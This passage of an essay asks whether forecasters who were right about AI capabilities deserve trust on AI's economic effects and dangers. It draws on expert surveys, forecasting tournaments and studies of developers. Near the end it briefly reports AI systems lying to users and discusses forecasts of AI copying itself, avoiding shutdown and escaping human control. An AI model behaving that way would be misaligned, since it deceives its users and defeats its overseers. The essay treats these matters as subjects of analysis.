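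Forecasters did much better in a later tournament, which American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Tetlock's team put the top 2% of its forecasters into special groups each year. These superforecasters did not regress to the mean the following year, although some experts had expected them to do worse once their luck ran out. The earlier formula would predict this if a long list of questions had already averaged out most of the luck, though working in an elite group probably helped too. The two studies suggest that a long, scored record is a much better reason to trust a forecaster than a professorship is. But they mostly concern politics and economics, and technology may be different.

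### Which experts on AI?

Anyone who wants to defer to experts on AI must first choose which experts, and AI researchers are one obvious choice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023. It was the third in a series of surveys whose earlier forecasts had a mixed record. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation. The table gives the dates by which their combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

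| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two dates from 2023 are 69 years apart, although machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, but they suspect the wording of the questions. Wording also affected answers to the question about tasks: researchers who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who had to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

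Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, and only 15% of the people they contacted took part. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the survey after ChatGPT. The researchers were probably right to change their minds, but they did so after an event everyone had seen. Even then, they thought AI was 27 years away from solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, as Williams reported, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

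In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts of when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for no more than five times the cost. On its panel, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so they reach it in about 2058. They also gave 25% by 2039, or about 20% overall. The experts were much less confident than Kokotajlo that such AI would arrive early, but they were far from calling the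 idea science fiction.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a panel of 339 experts, most of whom are not computer scientists. The 277 who answered the panel's second survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Economists are reasonable people to ask about jobs, but a newspaper that reports what "AI experts" think may be reporting mainly what other professions think. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four groups. This may be because the forecasts don't depend on training, or because all four groups read the same news.

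### How language researchers missed it

A layperson might instead defer to researchers in Bender's own field, natural language processing, which uses computers to study language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 327 of them for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. All had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

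The experts surveyed split almost evenly on Bender and Koller's question, with 51% agreeing that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in "some non-trivial sense". The share rose to 67% for a model that could also learn from images and other data. Many experts therefore shared Bender and Koller's view, but it was not the consensus, and a layperson could not have worked out who was right by counting the experts on each side.

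The answers also varied widely by region and gender. In the United States, 61% of researchers thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. The figures were 58% for men and 37% for women. Michael and colleagues let respondents choose their own definition of "understand", and different communities may have chosen different ones. But if everyone had weighed the evidence independently, such a large gap between the United States and Europe would be hard to explain, so the 327 answers probably represent far fewer than 327 independent judgements.

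Researchers also misjudged what their colleagues thought. They guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. A layperson who hears mainly from the field's loudest members will probably judge its majority opinion no better than these researchers did.

Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former language researchers, and many said they had been astonished. In 2017, Thomas McCoy's research team decided transformers were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford gave GPT-3 some logic questions to show his colleagues that it was only doing a party trick. After several attempts, he had to tell them it was much more than that. When Dugan read the 2022 survey, he thought its statements sounded like the work of "nutcases", and he dismissed people who expected scaling to lead to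 general intelligence. "And then ChatGPT comes out," he said. A week later, people at a conference were asking whether it would be the field's last.

A few insiders did foresee this progress. Sam Bowman, who helped run the 2022 survey and now works at Anthropic, used to check the results that teams submitted to a public leaderboard. He noticed that more and more of the progress came from scaling up old or simple ideas, and began to ask what would happen if this continued for a few years.

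These are 19 people's memories, and hindsight may have distorted them. Still, Potts and Dugan have no obvious reason to invent stories in which they were wrong. Their surprise shows that knowing a lot about language did not help most researchers predict how well the models would work, but not that those researchers were wrong about what the models' success means. Anna Rogers, another of the 19, still doesn't think anybody has solved language, and Bender calls the field's turn to chatbots a "dead end".

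### When silence is evidence

In 2015 Matthews relied on a different kind of consensus. He took the silence of computer scientists and insurers as a sign that AI wasn't a big deal. This misled him, but the rule behind it isn't a silly one. When somebody would probably have reacted to a danger, the lack of a reaction is evidence against it. The Bayes factor is

P(no reaction, given that the danger is real) / P(no reaction, given that it is not).

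Suppose a town may be at risk of flooding. Insurers have decades of claims to study and lose money if they misprice the risk, so there is a 90% chance that they have raised premiums if the risk is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. If premiums haven't gone up, the odds that the risk is real are multiplied by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, so someone who was undecided should now think it about 10% likely to be real.

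The calculation gives a very different result for AI in 2015. Even if AI was going to transform the world, there was perhaps a 5% chance that insurers would already be preparing for it, compared with 1% if it wasn't. Their lack of preparation therefore multiplies the odds of transformation by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, which moves an undecided listener from 50% to 49%. These percentages are invented, but nobody had ever insured against machines that could outthink people, so the true chance of an early reaction was surely low.

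The rule works when institutions have dealt with similar dangers before and soon find out if they are wrong. Gardner and Tetlock observe that weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals because they make explicit predictions and get quick, clear feedback. Most organisations spend a lot of money on forecasts but hardly ever check them. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the American army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless, and learned that the commanding general already knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

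Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Anyone who treated institutions' silence in 2015 as evidence against AI should treat this spending as evidence in its favour. But the spending should also be given less weight, because investors copy one another and have lost fortunes on technologies that were widely expected to work.

### What the public doubts

The public is more sceptical of AI than experts are. That scepticism can mean doubting that AI will ever do very much, or expecting it to do a great deal and disliking the idea. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel and members of the public about both.

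| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time? | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| How important will AI be by 2040, out of 10? | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Will AI be good for the United States over the next 20 years? | 57.5% yes | 69.8% yes | 42.0% yes |
| Will AI make people worse at forming meaningful relationships? | 68.4% yes | 50.9% yes | 66.7% yes |

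(On the scale of importance, credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.)

The first two rows show doubt about AI's power, and that doubt deserves little weight. The public has forecast less accurately than experts and superforecasters, and by May a new model had already beaten the public's prediction for the end of 2026. The public's rating of AI's importance also rose only 0.07 points in nine months, while the superforecasters' rose 0.39.

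The other two rows are about whether AI will do good, and nobody has a track record on questions like that. People who fear that chatbots will damage friendships aren't doubting the technology's ability, since a chatbot has to be fairly good company to keep people away from their friends. The experts share this fear, but they are more optimistic than the public about decisions. Among experts, 58.3% expect AI to make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public, while 39% of the public expect it to make people worse.

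Not everyone who dislikes AI supports the stochastic-parrot critique, and being bad at predicting benchmark scores is no reason to dismiss their dislike. Whether people want AI to help make their decisions depends partly on what they value, and they don't need to know how a transformer works to answer that question.

### Who gains from being believed

Interests can distort what even sincere experts believe. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias may explain only part of the difference.

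A person's interests don't make everything they say worthless. Suppose an independent researcher criticises 80% of bad drugs and 10% of good ones, while a company's researcher criticises 20% of bad drugs and 1% of good ones, and both praise the rest.

| Who is speaking | How far criticism favours "bad" | How far praise favours "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | 8 | 4.5 |
| Company researcher | 20 | 1.2 |

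Praise from a company researcher counts for almost nothing, but criticism from the same person counts for more than criticism from an independent researcher. Likewise, a listener should give more weight to an AI company's admission that its model failed a test than to its announcement of a record score.

Money is the most obvious interest in the AI dispute. Tal Linzen, a linguist at New York University who also works for Google, told Quanta Magazine that it is confusing to pretend a conversation is scientific when some participants "have a stake in a company that's potentially worth $50 billion". Many AI safety researchers depend on donors who believe that AI is dangerous, and Matthews works for one of the largest of these donors. Both sides also have books to sell, with titles that would make it hard for the writers to change their minds: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds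 It, Everyone Dies*, and Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*.

Professional standing probably matters at least as much. Iz Beltagy, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that when ChatGPT came out, many of the problems his colleagues were working on disappeared in a day. People who have spent years on such problems have a reason to hope that the chatbot hasn't really solved them. Other researchers gained from the change. Nazneen Rajani's work on an open version of ChatGPT helped her raise money for a company. In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of academics thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of researchers in industry. Industry researchers were less willing to criticise firms like their own employers, but most still did, which makes the complaint more credible.

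When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal is good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show that his forecasts are accurate.

Nearly every prominent person in the dispute has something to gain from one side being right, so a layperson can't choose a side by asking who has an interest. Statements that went against the speaker's interests or expectations are more useful. Potts set out to show his colleagues GPT-3's failures and had to report that he couldn't. His report is better evidence of what the model could do than anything OpenAI said at its release.

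## Whether being right about capabilities carries over to effects and dangers

Potts could test what GPT-3 could do by giving it logic questions. Nobody can yet test whether AI will put most people out of work, or kill them, so on those questions readers have to decide how much a forecaster's earlier success counts. The argument's fourth premise is that accuracy so far carries over to the questions now in dispute. There are at least four kinds of question, and a good record on one kind may be weak evidence of accuracy on another.

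| Kind of question | Example | Whose record bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | What will the best model score next December? | People with scored forecasts of AI progress |
| Economic and social effects | Will AI cause mass unemployment? | People who have correctly predicted the effects of AI or earlier technologies |
| Catastrophic risk | Will AI wipe out humanity by 2100? | Nobody's directly |
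| What the models are or understand | Does a chatbot know what its words mean? | Nobody's, though experiments on the models help |

Past forecasts of benchmark scores are relevant to next year's scores because the same companies are still improving the same sort of model. AI's effects also depend on employers, customers and laws. In the AI Digest survey, some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing each result. According to Epoch AI, these ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for AI companies' revenue. Everyone was forecasting the same revenue figure, so a single surprise explains the gap, but the respondents were clearly overconfident about revenue.

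Some critics also have a relevant record on effects. Bender and her co-authors gave few numbers in 2021, but they were right to warn about energy use, bias and readers who trust fluent text too much. That is a good reason to listen to them about similar harms in the future.

Forecasts of catastrophic risk are much harder to judge. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock explain that forecasting tournaments suit such forecasts badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe between 2023 and 2100, spread evenly, would put the chance of getting through the first four years at about 99%, so humanity's survival so far is little evidence against that estimate.

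Answers to questions about what the models are can't be scored, because there is no agreed outcome to check them against. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed people about computers that might one day have experiences of their own, and also asked them to guess how others in their professional group would answer. Of about 50 comparisons between how well people guessed and what they believed, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. There was little sign that the better guessers had a distinctive view of digital minds, but this is only a hint, because guessing colleagues' opinions is a different skill from predicting events.

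### The one direct test

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast both short-term questions and various risks by 2100. The organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions with their risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant, so they give no evidence that the best forecasters were consistently more or less worried than the others.

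A result like this can rule out a strong link but not a modest one. If there is no link at all, the correlation in a sample of n people still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). For 100 people that is 0.10, so anything between about −0.2 and 0.2 could easily be luck. Luck also affects the accuracy scores themselves, which makes any real link look weaker:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores).

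Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If it is 0.4, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.19, and a study of 100 people would miss it about half the time. The same study would almost certainly detect a true correlation of 0.6, which would show up as 0.38.

The 38 questions covered hydrogen, carbon capture and bioweapons as well as AI. Someone who forecast AI very well and hydrogen badly would have an ordinary total score, so the totals could have masked a link between skill at forecasting AI and beliefs about AI risk.

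The organisers had to compare accuracy with beliefs because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Good forecasters could be excellent judges of risk and still hold the same range of views as everyone else, if the evidence doesn't clearly favour one side. The null result doesn't prove that forecasting skill is limited to short-term questions, but it does mean that a listener can't use the two sides' accuracy scores to choose between high and low estimates of the danger.

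More questions resolve in 2030, including some on employment in rich countries and software's share of the American economy. They will extend the test from about three years to about eight, and from benchmarks to economic effects, though 2100 will still be 70 years away. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts, and if he hasn't, it will be about 1.1 in favour of the superforecasters.

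The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel may provide a cleaner test sooner, because accuracy would be judged on AI benchmarks and not on unrelated subjects such as hydrogen. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panel members who forecast those benchmarks most accurately and see what they believe about other topics.

### The same scores and different futures

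Accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle a dispute between people who expect the same scores. Lifland and Erdil, for example, expect the same scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence was around 2031, while Erdil's median for the year when AI pushes American economic growth above 5% was roughly 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

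These are different milestones, but a simplified version of the disagreement looks like this:

date of human-level AI = date when AI solves the benchmarks + time for everything the benchmarks leave out.

Suppose Lifland and Erdil both expect AI to solve today's benchmarks by 2028, but Lifland then adds three years to reach his forecast and Erdil adds thirty, giving 2031 and 2058. Every benchmark result before 2028 is equally likely on both views, so each has a Bayes factor of 1, and no number of such results would be a reason to prefer either man.

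The benchmarks leave out a lot. Epoch AI notes that the machine learning problems in RE-Bench are tidy, with quick feedback and few tasks at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A model could master the benchmark and still be unable to run a research project. But the missing skills could also come quickly once models solve the tidy problems, which is closer to what Lifland expects.

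The best-known forecasters disagree about AI's effect on jobs. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion held while Kokotajlo still worked at OpenAI, he, Cotra and Erdil estimated how long it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs then done entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so his four years will run out by 2028. Cotra and Kokotajlo both have very good records on AI progress, but anyone who wants to defer to them still has to decide which one to believe about jobs.

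### From writing code to releasing software

Programming is a good place to look for a gap between what AI can do and its effects, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools.

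The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised. Together they raised the number of saved code changes by up to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, meaning finished versions for other people to use, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. New apps had become more common overall, but total use of them in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

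Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. A simple model with two equally important stages shows how much this matters. Demirer and colleagues estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work. With that value,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

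When the code and review stages are both at 1, output is 1. If the amount of code rises 180%, to 2.8, and review stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26. But if code rises to 2.8 and review capacity doubles, output rises to about 2.3.

The study doesn't show that AI's effects will always be small, since they could grow quickly if AI takes over the reviewing too. The data also include no direct measure of quality and leave out software that companies write for their own use. Still, someone who correctly predicted that AI would write huge amounts of code would so far have been wrong to conclude that the world would soon have several times as much useful software.

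Economists expect a similar gap in the wider economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to forecast the American economy under different assumptions about AI. In the fastest scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030 and can do years of research in months or days. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for economic growth around 2050 was 3.5% a year if it happened, and 2.5% across all possibilities. No group predicted growth close to the 30% a year that Matthews still doubts.

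The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among the economists they surveyed, who disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose growth will be 3.5% in the fastest scenario and 2.5% otherwise. Raising the chance of the fastest scenario from 6.7% to 20%, the span of the middle half of the economists' answers, adds only 0.13 percentage points to expected growth. Keeping the chance at 14% but raising growth in that scenario to 8.4%, near the top of the range the economists considered plausible, adds 0.69 points.

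These economists may be wrong, since none of them has a record of forecasting an economy with such machines. They mostly reasoned from electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in 2025, far faster than even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected, but revenue doesn't measure how much more customers produce by using AI.

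### Fast machines and slow institutions

Someone can accept nearly everything the forecasters said about capabilities and still reject their picture of the next decade. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take roughly this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a "normal" technology, a category that for them includes electricity and the internet.

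Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may soon find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to ask whether testing could safely be made faster, and complain that enthusiasts ignore the trials while defenders of existing institutions only mention them. They also point out that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome all such obstacles, and so concentrate on slowing the technology down.

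Their position is harder to maintain if AI can do the slow parts itself, as the calculation about code review suggests. They take this possibility seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. The mathematical proofs of 2026 were easy to check because a computer could confirm every step. If agents start producing research that reviewers accept, or software releases catch up with the growth in code, Kapoor and colleagues will have to shorten their estimates. They are also starting an organisation to study these bottlenecks, so they have an interest in the bottlenecks being important.

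Nothing in the forecasters' record on benchmarks counts against this view, since Kapoor and colleagues now expect rapid progress on benchmarks too.

### How to check a diagnosis

Recht thinks critics shouldn't be judged by their forecasts at all. In his view, they diagnose what is wrong with the people and companies building AI, and their warnings are in those diagnoses. One example from his reading list for graduate students is Chiang's argument that engineers' fear of an all-powerful AI diverts them from their unease about capitalism's pursuit of growth and the concentration of power.

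The distinction is fair. A doctor who says a patient has a weak heart has said something useful without naming the date of a heart attack. But a diagnosis that fits every possible patient is worthless, and doctors have ways to check theirs. They can run a test that would come out differently if the patient had some other illness, ask a second doctor who hasn't heard the first one's opinion, or see whether the treatment works.

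Some criticism of AI passes this kind of check. Bender's diagnosis that readers supply much of the meaning they find in a chatbot's answers implies that people will trust a longer answer more even if it is no more accurate, and experimenters found that they do. Chiang's claim is harder to test, but it suggests that the people with the most to gain from the AI industry's growth should be the most attached to the idea of a superintelligence, and that they should rarely give up money because of it. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares is one case that doesn't fit. A proper test would compare many people inside and outside the industry, and someone other than the person who drew up the reading list should grade it.

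Recht, too, goes beyond diagnosis. He writes that critics correctly point out "inevitable outcomes of power imbalances", and calling an outcome inevitable is a forecast. Critics who want credit when such outcomes occur need to say beforehand what would count as one.

Even if Recht is right about the companies building AI, AI could still be dangerous. Greedy people can build dangerous machines, and may be more likely to than careful people. Anyone who accepts his account therefore has a reason to take warnings about the companies' products more seriously, including the warnings Recht dislikes.

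### One picture of the future

The strongest argument that being right about capabilities carries over to effects and dangers is that many forecasters based their predictions and warnings on the same model of the world. They expected general methods and more computing power to keep producing new abilities, AI to speed up its own development, and people eventually to lose control of it. The first expectation has largely come true, after most experts doubted it. It seems arbitrary to accept that one now and still dismiss the others as science fiction.

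AI 2027 is a good example of such a combined picture. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland agreed that many of the scenario's concrete details were unlikely. But he said that he and his co-authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely on the most important points, including timing and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

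Being right about capabilities carries over to dangers to some extent, because danger from very capable AI requires very capable AI. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that such AI will arrive soon, and a 40% chance that people would lose control of it if it did. The overall risk is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If rapid progress raises the first figure to 90%, the risk triples to 36%. For a second listener, who thinks the chance of losing control is only 1%, the risk also triples, from 0.3% to 0.9%. Both should worry more than before, but the forecasters' success doesn't help settle their disagreement about how likely people are to lose control.

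Someone can accept a forecast of powerful AI without changing their estimate of the danger. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Yet their final median estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the worried group.

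The researchers identified four disputes behind the gap. The early successes bear on them very unequally.

| Disputed question | What the forecasters' record adds |
|---|---|
| How soon will AI far surpass people at everything? | Quite a lot, since progress has been faster than most people expected |
| How often will AI develop goals that could lead to human extinction? | A little, since models sometimes deceive their users |
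| Will it remain difficult for an advanced AI to kill everyone? | Almost nothing |
| How well will society respond? | Little in the forecasters' favour, since their worst misses were often about politics and public opinion |

The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics relied partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Superforecasters who made similar assumptions about AI benchmarks were badly wrong, so the sceptics should move their dates earlier. But the same assumption would have worked well for forecasting hydrogen and carbon capture, and an earlier date alone isn't evidence of what goals AI systems will have.

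Prospect reports that Kokotajlo told the New York Times that developers are catching AI systems in lies that nobody instructed or trained them to tell. People worried about misalignment predicted this sort of behaviour, so it is some evidence for their view. But a model that lies about finishing a task is very far from one that has the goal of getting rid of people, and someone who thought the first was likely and the second absurd would not be surprised by these lies either.

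The worried participants also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 33% chance. One participant in the online discussion of the results answered that survival may also require many things to go right, so the number of steps doesn't automatically favour the sceptics. But most of the forecasters' successes came from noticing a trend and expecting it to continue, and success with such a short argument is weak evidence that the same people are good at long ones.

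A record on capabilities can still be some evidence of a person's general judgement. Suppose a forecaster is right about capabilities 80% of the time, and there is a one in four chance that the same skill extends to questions about danger. If it doesn't, the forecaster's opinion on danger is no better than a coin toss. Taking both cases together, the forecaster has a 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 57.5% chance of being right about danger. That is enough to move an undecided listener a little, but much less than an 80% chance would. The one in four is a guess, and the tournament's results are too imprecise to provide a measured figure.

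Forecasts of dangerous behaviour would be better evidence about danger. One of the most useful questions the two groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations instead of theory, and a negative one would reassure the others. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer to even one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would, on average, close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, and of many of its abilities, would close even less.
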